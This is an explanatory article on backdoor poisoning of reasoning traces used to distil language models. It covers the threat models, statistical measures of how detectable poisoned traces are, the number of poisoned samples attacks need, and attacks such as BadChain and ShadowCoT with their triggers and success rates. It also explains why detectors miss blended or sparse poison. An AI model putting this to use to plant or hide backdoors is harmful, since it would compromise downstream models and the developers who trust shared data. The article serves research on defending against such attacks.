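# Backdoored reasoning traces that look statistically like clean ones

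## How reasoning traces are reused for training and how a backdoor gets in

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Developers collect traces from one model, the teacher, and train another model, the student, to write similar text. Many then publish the collection, and other developers train on it too. Anyone who can add material to such a collection can therefore influence models they have no direct access to. A poisoned trace is one that an attacker has altered, or deliberately chosen, to plant a behaviour in the student. Researchers have built several kinds of poisoned traces, and some read like ordinary reasoning. Whether a statistical test could still tell them from clean traces depends on the kind of poison and on which formal definition of "indistinguishable" one uses.

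### How a student learns from a trace

Take a problem from school chemistry. A technician mixes 200 g of a 10% salt solution with 300 g of a 20% salt solution. What is the concentration of the mixture? A clean trace might run:

1. The first solution contains 10% of 200 g, which is 20 g of salt.
2. The second contains 20% of 300 g, which is 60 g of salt.
3. Together that makes 80 g of salt.
4. The mixture weighs 200 + 300 = 500 g.
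5. 80 / 500 = 0.16, so the concentration is 16%.
6. Check: 16% lies between 10% and 20%, and closer to 20%, which fits, because there is more of the stronger solution.

The final answer is 16%. One training sample is the triple (question, trace, answer), or (q, r, a) in symbols.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the output one wants from it. The student receives the question and has to predict the teacher's text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), each time with the question and all the teacher's earlier tokens in view. The training program looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher in fact wrote, and adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that this probability rises. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*,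 write the quantity that training minimises as

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(rᵢ, aᵢ | qᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, the sum runs over all samples, and p_θ(r, a | q) is the probability that the student would produce exactly this trace and this answer to this question. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) splits the logarithm into one term per token. If a trace has 5,000 tokens and its answer has five, the trace supplies 99.9% of the terms, so nearly all of what the student learns from that sample is how to reason like the teacher. None of the terms depends on whether a step is true, so training pushes the student to reproduce a false step just as it does a true one.

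The practice took off in January 2025. According to the newsletter The Sequence (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write around 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and fine-tuned several open models on them without reinforcement learning (training by reward).

### The trade in public traces

Running a large teacher model over hundreds of thousands of questions is expensive, and so is finding out which traces make good training data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out and released the resulting datasets. They trained a small model on the largest dataset, which has 1.2 million samples, and it scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. That was 15.3 points higher than DeepSeek's own student model of similar size. Few developers have a reason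 to generate their own traces when they can download data of that quality for free.

Many people download public reasoning traces. In January 2026, *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) listed popular trace datasets on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models and data. OpenThoughts-114k, an earlier release by Guha and colleagues with 114,000 questions, had 76,000 downloads a month. OpenR1-Math-220k, with 450,000 rows, had 14,000, and Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning, with 5.7 million rows, had 12,000. Hugging Face's *Datasets Wrapped 2025* reports that more than 230 models were trained on OpenThoughts-114k alone.

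These counts understate the reach of a dataset, because developers also build new datasets out of old ones. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, traced the sources of 83 influential training datasets and built a family tree of 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had the deepest ancestry, averaging almost three generations. Datasets inherit defects through these links. Nineteen contained questions from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. One of them, Caco-1.3M, had inherited 38% of the benchmark Omni-Math, although its makers never added Omni-Math themselves. Li and colleagues were looking for leaked test questions, not poison, but a poisoned trace in an ancestor would reach its descendants by the same route unless somebody filtered it out.

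Tracing a sample back to its source can be difficult even for careful users. The training mixture for *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented model, includes a dataset that merges four others, one of which is OpenThoughts3. *SoFT* (2026) takes all its reasoning data from public releases and lists the teacher as "unspecified" wherever the upstream teacher is unknown. A new dataset can also become popular without a well-known publisher. In June 2026, a dataset called Fable-5-traces, named after an Anthropic model and uploaded under the account name Glint-Research, was near the top of Hugging Face's trending list with 23,200 downloads.

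### What an attacker plants, and where it sits

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), separates explicit triggers, such as a fixed string of characters or an added sentence, from implicit ones, such as a writing style or a grammatical structure. A trigger can be even less conspicuous. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) use a particular mathematical problem as the trigger, however the user words it. In the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, the trigger is a topic, such as online privacy, that need not occur anywhere in the poisoned data. They call this "targeted poisoning"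 rather than a backdoor, but it also plants a behaviour that a specific condition sets off.

The planted behaviour can be almost anything a model can do, such as giving a wrong number, promoting a product, putting a security hole in code, or producing a rambling trace that wastes computing time. To measure whether an attack worked, researchers give the trained model questions that meet the attacker's condition. The attack success rate is the share of those questions on which the behaviour appears. Chaudhari and colleagues pair each test question with a scoring function that returns 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if not, then average the scores. In one example, the question is how to secure a home wifi network, and the score is 1 if the response recommends NordVPN, a commercial privacy service. A clean model may sometimes recommend NordVPN too, so a success rate means little without the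 rate for the same model trained on clean data. The rate can also depend on whether researchers check the trace or the answer, because a planted behaviour can appear in the trace without reaching the answer.

An attacker can poison any part of the triple. The most obvious design changes all three parts. In ShadowCoT, which both Foerster and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues describe, a poisoned sample has a question with an added trigger, a coherent but flawed trace, and the wrong answer that the trace leads to. In the salt problem, this would mean an odd phrase at the end of the question, a bad step somewhere in the middle of the trace, and an answer other than 16%. The wrong answer is the weak point, because a program can check answers against a key. An attacker can avoid this weakness by altering only the trace and leaving the question and correct answer alone, which is called clean-label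 trace poisoning.

An attacker can also decide which samples, or whose outputs, go into the dataset while leaving every individual sample unremarkable. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tests an extreme case, in which a student trains on number sequences or replies to everyday instructions written by a teacher with a backdoor. The experiment tests whether the student acquires the backdoor even though none of this output directly teaches it. Number sequences are not reasoning traces, so any result would need separate confirmation for traces, but the design shows that an inspector can examine every sample and find nothing.

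### The attacker and the defender

Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the attacker takes a clean dataset, changes the traces of some of its samples, and uploads the result to a public site, where somebody downloads it and fine-tunes a model on it. The attacker doesn't control the training but can expect it to be supervised fine-tuning, since that is what such datasets are for. The attacker also wants the finished model to do well in ordinary use, because nobody deploys a model that has visibly got worse. Chaudhari and colleagues even require the model's benchmark scores to improve, and in their experiments scores rose by 10 to 15% on three standard benchmarks. Presumably most of that gain comes from training on reasoning data and the clean version would have produced it too, but the user has no clean version to compare with.

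Foerster and colleagues also consider an attacker who uploads a model that already contains the backdoor, which leaves the victim with no training data to inspect. An attacker can also publish a backdoored teacher and wait for others to train students from it, as in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), where the teacher supervises the student's own attempts during training. However, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that earlier backdoors mostly failed to pass from teacher to student. The suspected reason is that their triggers rarely appeared in the text used for the transfer. Backdoors designed with the likely training text in mind did pass. An attacker who tampers with the traces directly doesn't have to guess what that text will be.

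The defender is the person who downloads the data. They can read, test and discard any sample before training starts, or reject the whole dataset. They do not know the trigger, the planted behaviour, the share of poisoned samples, or whether any samples are poisoned.

Developers check reasoning traces rather little, and mostly check the final answer. For *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), a teacher model answered 1,800 economics questions, a program compared each final answer with the correct one, and the 868 samples with correct answers became training data. Guha and colleagues did much the same for the mathematics and code in OpenThoughts-114k. For their later set of 1.2 million samples, they tried several ways of filtering answers, found that none produced a better student model than no filter, and dropped the step. That was sensible for quality, but it means a wrong answer no longer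 keeps a sample out. Other users check only the format. The main corpus in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) comes from a public Nvidia dataset of 545,844 records. Preparation removed 428 records with broken markup and 9,158 that were too long, leaving about 906 million tokens for training. A person reading 250 words a minute would need some 45,000 hours to read them, assuming three words to every four tokens.

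### Long traces and honest mistakes

The six-step trace for the salt problem is far shorter than a real one. *Compress-Distill* (2026) gives average trace lengths for two teachers. On GSM8k, a collection of school word problems not much harder than the salt problem, one teacher averaged 1,689 tokens and the other 633. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they averaged 6,923 and 4,191. Newer models can write much longer traces. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro used 18,599 tokens on a problem it solved and 94,254 on one it got wrong.

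Much of this text does not lead to the answer. A more realistic trace for the salt problem might begin by averaging 10% and 20% to get 15%, then notice that the two solutions have different weights, drop the 15%, and only then start on step 1. The answer would still be 16%, but the trace would contain a false statement that nobody planted. Foerster and colleagues give a milder example, finding the expected sum of two dice. The quick way is to add 3.5 and 3.5, but a trace may start to list all 36 outcomes before switching to it. They argue that poisoned steps are hard to spot because a malicious detour can look like any other. They concede that large leaps of logic might stand out in a small academic dataset, but expect filtering to be much harder at the scale of real datasets.

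Unnecessary steps are also normal. Hwang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 full traces and, separately, on the same traces with the middle cut out. The model trained on the shortened traces did slightly better, averaging 75.2 against 73.5 on three benchmarks. So if a step in the middle of a trace contributes nothing to the answer, that is poor evidence that an attacker wrote it.

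Corrections are so common that they carry little information by themselves. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) collected 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote on AIME problems. They had the same model label each place where a trace retracts a conclusion, redoes a derivation or abandons an approach, and score each reversal's severity. Traces with wrong answers contained more reversals, and these tended to cluster late. But between 77% and 84% of the traces with correct answers also contained at least one moderate-to-severe reversal, so a defender who discarded every trace with such a reversal would lose about four-fifths of the correct ones.

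## What it means for poisoned and clean traces to be indistinguishable

Reversals are so common in honest traces that one more in a poisoned trace attracts no attention. But poisoned traces might contain slightly more reversals on average, or favour certain words, and a program could count these even if no reader noticed them. Whether the two kinds of trace are indistinguishable therefore depends on how far their distributions differ. Let P be the distribution of clean traces, where P(x) is the probability that ordinary generation would produce the trace x. Let Q be the distribution of poisoned traces, where Q(x) is the probability that the attacker's method would produce x.

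### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. An event here is any property a trace can have, such as containing a false step or running past 5,000 tokens. In symbols,

TV(P, Q) = max_A |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σₓ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where A ranges over all events and x over all possible traces. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trace in common.

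Suppose clean and poisoned traces differ only in how many reversals they contain. Among clean traces, 20% have none, 50% have one and 30% have several. Among poisoned traces, the shares are 10%, 50% and 40%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and the total variation distance is half their sum, or 0.1.

A per-trace test divides all possible traces into those it flags and those it lets through, so "the test flags this trace" is itself an event. Its probability under Q is the true positive rate (TPR), and its probability under P is the false positive rate (FPR). Since no event has a larger gap than the total variation distance,

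TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q)

In the example, a test that flags every trace with several reversals has a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 30%. This 10-point gap is the largest the inequality allows, so no other test can have a larger one. The inequality is a textbook result that is also used in other fields. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies it to attackers who try to work out which images a model was trained on. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives an equivalent statement for telling human from AI text. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). At a distance of 0.1, that is 45%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

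Because of the inequality, a successful test proves that two distributions are far apart, but a failed test doesn't show how close they are. Chaudhari and colleagues had an LLM judge score 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces for consistency, with a cut-off at which it flagged 14% of the clean ones. It flagged 41% of the poisoned traces in which the planted reasoning sat in a separate block, so the distance for that version is around 0.27 or more, give or take sampling error. When a language model had blended the planted reasoning into the rest, the judge flagged 18%. That is 4 points above the rate for clean traces, a gap that could easily be chance with samples of this size. The distance could be near zero, or it could be large and this judge failed to detect it.

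### The best possible test

If a defender knew both P and Q, the best test would be to compute the likelihood ratio Q(x) / P(x) for each trace and flag the traces where it exceeds some threshold. Flagging a trace x adds P(x) to the false positive rate and Q(x) to the true positive rate. For a given limit on false positives, the defender therefore catches the most poisoned traces by flagging those with the highest likelihood ratio first and stopping at the limit. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. With the threshold at 1, the test reaches the total variation bound exactly.

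In practice, defenders know neither P nor Q. They can estimate P from reference data, but Q depends on the attacker's choices. Most practical tests therefore replace the ratio with a cruder score, which Schnell points out can make the two distributions harder to tell apart but never easier.

A detector can miss nearly all of the statistical difference between poisoned and clean traces. One attack by Chaudhari and colleagues promotes a chemistry textbook that does not exist. If every poisoned trace names the book, as both of their published examples do, then the probability that a trace names it is about 1 under Q and about 0 under P. The total variation distance is then close to 1, and a likelihood-ratio test would catch nearly every poisoned trace. The judge and a perplexity filter did poorly on such traces only because neither tested for that title, which a defender would have no reason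 to test for.

Longer traces can give the best test more evidence and never give it less. How much they help depends on the poison. Every sentence adds a little evidence if an attacker shifts the style of the whole trace, but when the attacker changes one step out of two hundred, only that step provides any.

### Differences that nobody can compute

Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if their total variation distance is zero or too small to matter. No test can then separate them, however much computation it uses. Computational indistinguishability is a weaker condition that allows the distance to be large, as long as no efficient test can find the difference. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

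A standard example from cryptography is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key, say 256 bits, into a million bits that look random. It has at most 2^256 possible outputs, a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length. Someone with unlimited time could try every key and tell the outputs from truly random strings almost without error, so the total variation distance between the two is almost exactly 1. Yet for a good generator, as far as anyone knows, no test that finishes in a reasonable time does noticeably better than guessing.

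*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this standard to backdoors. It criticized earlier researchers for using "undetectable" colloquially, which leads to a cycle of new attacks and new detectors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in certain simple classifiers so that no efficient algorithm can find it, even given the full model and its training data.

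That proof does not cover poisoned traces, because it concerns model weights and a trainer who uses the training data honestly and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail their strictest definition, because existing defences can find the statistical marks that such data leave. Chaudhari and colleagues do not prove either kind of indistinguishability for traces, and their evidence is that two types of detector performed poorly.

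### Fluent, predictable, or missed by a detector

Claims about poisoned data are often weaker than either definition. The most common claim is that the text is fluent, but fluent traces can still be easy to detect. For example, the traces that recommend the invented textbook are fluent, and a search for one phrase would find them.

Low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the text, can be a very misleading sign that a trace is clean. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) studies traces that a teacher model's owner alters on purpose so that nobody can train a good student on them. These alterations aren't backdoor poison, but the owner also wants them to be hard to spot. One existing method interferes with the teacher's choice of each token. On the school word problems of GSM8K, the altered traces had a perplexity 9 to 18% lower than clean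 ones, but an LLM judge's rating of their coherence, fluency and completeness fell from 4.89 to between 3.04 and 1.35, depending on the strength of the interference. Many of these traces had collapsed into loops, which are easy to predict, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would have kept them.

The two measures also disagreed in the other direction. When Hartman and colleagues deleted five sentences from each trace, perplexity rose by 65% but the judge's rating fell only to 4.68. Anyone who calls traces hard to distinguish based on only one such measure has probably either chosen the measure that supports the claim or been lucky.

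Other claims concern only the question. An attack may use no odd trigger phrase, so its questions look like any others. In clean-label trace poisoning, the distance is zero by construction if a test uses only the questions and final answers. This puts no limit on the distance between complete samples, because including the trace can raise the distance but not lower it. Even a trace that looks ordinary on its own may be an odd response to its question, and a test can detect this only if it uses both.

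### Clean compared with what?

There is no single distribution of clean traces, although P has so far stood for one. Schnell makes the same point about human prose, which varies with the writer's age, education, subject and native language. He describes a 2023 experiment in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Other researchers later used data from one graduate admissions test to build detectors for its essays, and reported almost perfect separation with no sign of bias against non-native writers. A good deal of the improvement came from the better-matched comparison.

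Traces also vary with the teacher, the kind of question and the filtering. If a defender takes reference data from the wrong teacher, clean traces will look unusual, if only because of their length. The right teacher is not always on record.

A poor match between poisoned and clean traces can also make poison look easier to find than it is. In the detector experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, the poisoned traces were all about organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. A detector that flagged every trace on organic chemistry would have scored very well by detecting only the topic. An informative comparison would use clean traces on the same chemistry questions.

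Defenders face a further limit if they cap the false positive rate for each clean source separately. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers a university that allows a false positive rate of at most 1% for each student. The detector's true positive rate then cannot exceed 1% plus the distance between AI text and the most similar student's writing. If that distance is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of AI-written work. For a dataset that mixes several teachers, the corresponding limit depends on the teacher whose clean traces most resemble the poisoned ones.

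Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) state in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that if nothing constrains what counts as clean, any data can count as clean. They study the related problem of detecting whether a model saw some of a benchmark's questions during training. They require that a classifier that sees only the text cannot tell the two comparison groups apart. In one of their audits, the groups came from different collections, and all six comparisons failed this check.

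### Flagging traces one at a time

In a dataset of 1,000 traces, 10 of them poisoned, a test with a 20% true positive rate and a 10% false positive rate would flag 2 of the poisoned traces and 99 of the 990 clean ones. A person who inspects the 101 flagged traces will find that about one in fifty is poisoned, assuming they can recognise a poisoned trace.

The rates that Chaudhari and colleagues measured give a similar result. Their judge flagged 18% of poisoned traces and 14% of clean ones, so it would flag about 2 of 10 poisoned traces along with 139 clean ones. At its stricter setting, the rates were 4% and 2%, so it would flag on average fewer than one poisoned trace and 20 clean ones. Because poisoned traces are rare, even a far better test would flag mostly clean ones. At the rates in Schnell's worked example, a test would flag 95% of poisoned traces and 5% of clean ones, but only 16%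 of the traces it flagged would be poisoned.

How much this matters depends on what the defender does next. Accusing a student on such evidence would be indefensible, but deleting a tenth of a training set is often tolerable, and the false positives hurt nobody. However, the 8 poisoned traces that stay in the data may be enough to implant the backdoor.

A test's usefulness also depends on the two rates themselves, not just the gap between them. A test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of zero has the same 10-point gap as the test above. In the same dataset it flags one poisoned trace and no clean ones, and that one flag would be enough to justify rejecting the dataset. The total variation distance is the same in both cases, but here the evidence is concentrated in a few traces that clean generation would hardly ever produce, instead of being spread thinly over many.

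### Testing the dataset as a whole

A dataset-level test asks only whether there is any poison in the collection. Pooling can make weak evidence strong. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if a defender has many independent texts from one source, the total variation distance between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast, even where single texts are hard to classify. That argument assumes that all the texts are human or all are from a machine. An attacker who poisons 1% of a dataset leaves the other 99% clean. A trace drawn at random then follows the mixture

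(1 − ε)P + εQ

where ε is the share of poisoned traces, and this mixture lies at a distance of only ε · TV(P, Q) from P. At 1% that is at most 0.01.

The simplest dataset-level test gives every trace a score, such as its perplexity, and compares the average with the average for clean traces. Measure the score in units of its standard deviation among clean traces, which is its typical spread. Suppose that poisoning raises a trace's score by d of these units, and that m of the n traces are poisoned. The average then moves by m·d/n. The average of n independent clean scores fluctuates by chance with a standard error of 1/√n. Dividing one by the other gives

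shift = m·d / √n standard errors

The table below shows the results for d = 1, a sizeable effect. The last column is the normal approximation for a test that raises a false alarm on 5% of clean datasets.

| Poisoned traces | All traces | Share poisoned | Shift in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.32 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 3.2 | 94% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.03 | 5% |

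If 1% of the traces are poisoned, making the dataset a hundred times larger makes the poison ten times easier to detect, but if the number of poisoned traces stays at 10, the same growth makes it ten times harder, and the test's detection rate falls to its false alarm rate. Shihab and colleagues find the same rule for contaminated benchmarks, where detectability depends on the product of the share of affected items, their separability, and the square root of the sample size. They also warn that a negative result means little without the test's power, which is its chance of detecting contamination that is present. In the first row of the table, for example, the test finds nothing in 95% of clean datasets and in 91% of poisoned ones. Their experiments also give reason for caution about the formula, because the sample sizes calculated from the normal approximation were unreliable in all nine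 cases that passed their checks.

Reference data matter even more here than for single traces. Suppose a defender's reference traces are clean but come from a slightly different source, so their average score is off by 0.01 standard deviations. With 100,000 traces to test, this error amounts to 0.01 × √100,000, or about 3.2 standard errors, the same as the shift from 1,000 poisoned traces. A large enough dataset will differ detectably from almost any reference, whether or not it is poisoned.

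### When a few traces stand far out

An average is poor at detecting poisoned traces that are few but extreme. If 10 traces in a dataset of 100,000 are poisoned with d = 5, the average moves by 0.16 standard errors, which is too little to detect. Counting the traces that score above 4.5 works better because the clean traces, which add noise to the average, add almost nothing to this count. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, a clean dataset of this size contains 0.3 such traces on average, so usually none, while the poisoned dataset contains about seven.

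Statisticians call this problem the detection of sparse mixtures. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analysed a test that does not need to know in advance where to set the cut-off. It starts from a p-value for each item, the probability that a clean item would score at least as high. By definition, about 5% of clean items have a p-value below 0.05, about 1% have one below 0.01, and so on. The test compares the actual fraction with the expected one at every level up to some limit α₀ and keeps the largest standardised excess:

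HC = max over α ≤ α₀ of √n · (fraction with p ≤ α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The name "higher criticism" comes from the statistician John Tukey. He told of a young psychologist who was proud of 11 significant results out of 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would have produced 12.5 on average.

The best cut-off is often higher than one would guess. In one of their simulations, Donoho and Jin shifted 1,000 out of a million scores by 2.04 standard deviations. This shifts the average of all the scores by 2.04 standard errors, which is borderline. Counting scores above 2.04 works better, because the excess is about 3.4 times the chance fluctuation. Counting scores above 4.08, twice the shift, works better still. Clean data would have about 23 scores that high, and the shifted items add another 21, which is more than four times the chance fluctuation. The higher cut-off works better because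 high scores become rare much faster among clean items than among shifted ones.

Donoho and Jin derive a detection boundary, a minimum shift for each degree of sparsity below which every test fails, even the likelihood-ratio test. For 10 poisoned traces, the boundary is at about d = 1.5 in a dataset of 1,000 and d = 2.7 in one of 100,000. These values are approximate because the boundary is exact only as n grows without limit, but d = 1 is below both, so in the table's first and last rows a test of the tail would not detect the poisoning either. In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2012) extend the theory well beyond normal distributions and find that higher criticism remains optimal.

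All of this assumes that the defender knows how clean scores behave in the far tail. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) drops that assumption, but real traces are still hard to test. Under a normal distribution, a score above 4.5 occurs about once in 300,000 clean traces, so checking that rate directly would take well over 300,000 of them. Clean traces that ramble or loop may also be much more common than they would be under a normal distribution, in which case they fill the region where poisoned traces should stand out.

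### How many poisoned traces an attack needs

Whether large datasets favour the defender depends on how m grows with n. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share instead, the shift m·d/√n would grow with n, and large datasets would be comparatively safe. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens for the standard runs. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as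 much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers use traces. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples to answer in German after a trigger. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. A curve fitted to such results suggests that the number required grows about as fast as log log n, where n is the dataset size, so it is practically constant.

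If the number of poisoned samples stays constant, the shift in the average, measured in standard errors, falls towards zero as the dataset grows. For 90 poisoned samples with d = 1, the shift is 2.8 standard errors in a dataset of 1,000 samples, 0.9 in 10,000 and 0.28 in 100,000. The attack works equally well at all three sizes, but the test of the average goes from fairly good to useless. An 80% chance of detection at a 5% false alarm rate requires a shift of about 2.5 standard errors, and an attack that needs 90 samples drops below that once the dataset exceeds about 1,300.

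However, the constant varies widely with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call in a small agent model by fine-tuning. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. A test of the average, again with d = 1, would detect an attack of that size in datasets of up to about 160,000 samples. For another agent backdoor, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that neither 2,500 nor 50,000 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens achieved a success rate above 1.4%, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. Extra clean data does not always protect a model either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that failed on their own but planted a reliable backdoor when mixed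 with clean examples of the same task.

None of these four studies used reasoning traces as the poison, so the near-constant count is extrapolated from web documents and ordinary fine-tuning samples. Chaudhari and colleagues tested traces, but their experiments do not settle whether it holds there. They poisoned 1% of the traces in two datasets of different sizes, 10 out of 1,000 in one and 200 out of 20,000 in the other. When they varied the share, they kept the dataset size fixed, so the count changed with it.

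## Inserted reasoning steps: BadChain and later attacks

The oldest design for a poisoned trace adds a single step just before the answer. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, introduced it as an attack on prompts, not on training data. Users of that period often put a few worked examples, called demonstrations, in front of their question to get better reasoning. The attacker alters some of them. Each altered demonstration has a trigger in its question, one extra step after the correct ones, and an answer changed to match:

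[question + trigger, step 1, …, step M, extra step, changed answer]

In arithmetic, the extra step multiplies the result by 2.1. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt and repeats it when the user's question contains the trigger, either a short string of characters or a phrase of two to five rare words. The attack doesn't retrain the model, so the attacker must control the prompt every time, for example by running a prompt-writing service or intercepting messages.

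### How well BadChain worked

Xiang and colleagues tested four models on three mathematics benchmarks, two common-sense benchmarks and one that asks for the last letters of words. They used both single responses and majority votes over ten responses. They counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the extra step and the answer that followed from it, even if the earlier working was wrong. The average success rates were 76.6% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. When the answer also had to be 2.1 times the correct one, Llama 2's rate on the competition problems of MATH fell from 82% to 5%, because it got most of those problems wrong even without the attack.

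The attack depends on the extra reasoning step. When Xiang and colleagues changed only the questions and answers in the demonstrations, the success rate never exceeded 18.3%. A model that reasons well will apparently not abandon a correct derivation for an unexplained answer, but it will carry out one more operation. The trigger's position can also matter a great deal. On GSM8K, GPT-4 followed the trigger 97% of the time when it came at the end of the question and 10% of the time when it came at the beginning.

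Xiang and colleagues also tried two defences, shuffling the steps within each demonstration and shuffling all the words, to break the link between the extra step and the wrong answer. On GSM8K, shuffling steps cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 97.0% to 37.7%, which still leaves a working attack, and lowered the model's accuracy with clean demonstrations from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling words cut the success rate to 0.4%, but accuracy fell to 53.5%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that neither defence is effective. That is too harsh for the two common-sense benchmarks, where shuffling words reduced the success rate to 5.3% and 0.7% and lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points on each. Neither defence would work on training traces, however, because a student model trained on shuffled words would learn to write shuffled words.

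BadChain is now mostly of historical interest, because reasoning models write long traces without demonstrations, but newer models are still vulnerable to it. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on models from 2024 and 2025, using five of the same benchmarks. The attack's average success rate was 59% on Llama 3 8B, 90% on Llama 3.3 70B, 73% on Qwen3 8B and 81% on Qwen3 32B. In both families the larger model was more vulnerable, which fits the earlier finding about GPT-4.

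### Moving the step into training data

An attacker who wants a lasting effect can put the extra step into training traces, but the evidence on whether this works is contradictory. *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on data in which 5% of the samples followed BadChain's pattern, and the average attack success rate was 0.15% or lower on every model. *ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) re-implemented BadChain on three older models and reported an average success rate of 80.1%.

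Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Zhao and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, while Zeng and colleagues require the specific answer the attacker chose. Zhao and colleagues also describe their version as prompt-based, so it may have involved no training on BadChain samples. Zeng and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) one twentieth of that in ShadowCoT, which may have been too low to plant the pattern. Both teams were promoting their own attacks and had little reason to make BadChain work as well as it could. So it remains unclear whether a small share of such traces can plant a backdoor.

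ShadowCoT also alters the question, the trace and the answer, but its flawed traces contain varied mistakes instead of one fixed operation. Zhao and colleagues wrote some of these traces by hand, collected others from existing datasets and from models' real errors, and had language models generate the rest.

Only part of this attack is in the data. Zhao and colleagues identify the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) that are most active on a task and train a second set of parameters for them. The model switches to this second set whenever a question resembles the trigger. While the model writes, one mechanism shifts its internal activations and another shifts the probabilities of the next token. The attack also includes a stage of reinforcement learning. The attacker must distribute a modified model to deliver these parts, so they don't reach a victim who downloads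 only the traces.

The headline rates, 94.4% attack success and 88.4% hijacking success, come from different experiments. The first is the best single result, for Mistral-7B on an algebra benchmark, and the second is from a test of the method's components. The averages in the main comparison are 91.2% and 84.9%. Attack success counts any wrong answer, so a clean Mistral-7B would already have a rate of 11.3% on the algebra benchmark. Hijacking success is the share of steps that differ from a reference solution, so an honest trace that takes another route would also raise it.

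Without the two mechanisms that operate during writing, attack success dropped to 78.4%. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters instead of selected heads, attack success was 93.1%, slightly higher than with the complete method. Poisoned traces might therefore be enough on their own, but it is unclear which other components they kept in that run.

Hu and colleagues describe two related attacks. SABER corrupts intermediate steps in reasoning about code, so that the finished program is valid but does the wrong thing. DarkMind uses doctored examples to place its trigger inside the reasoning, so the user's question doesn't have to contain one.

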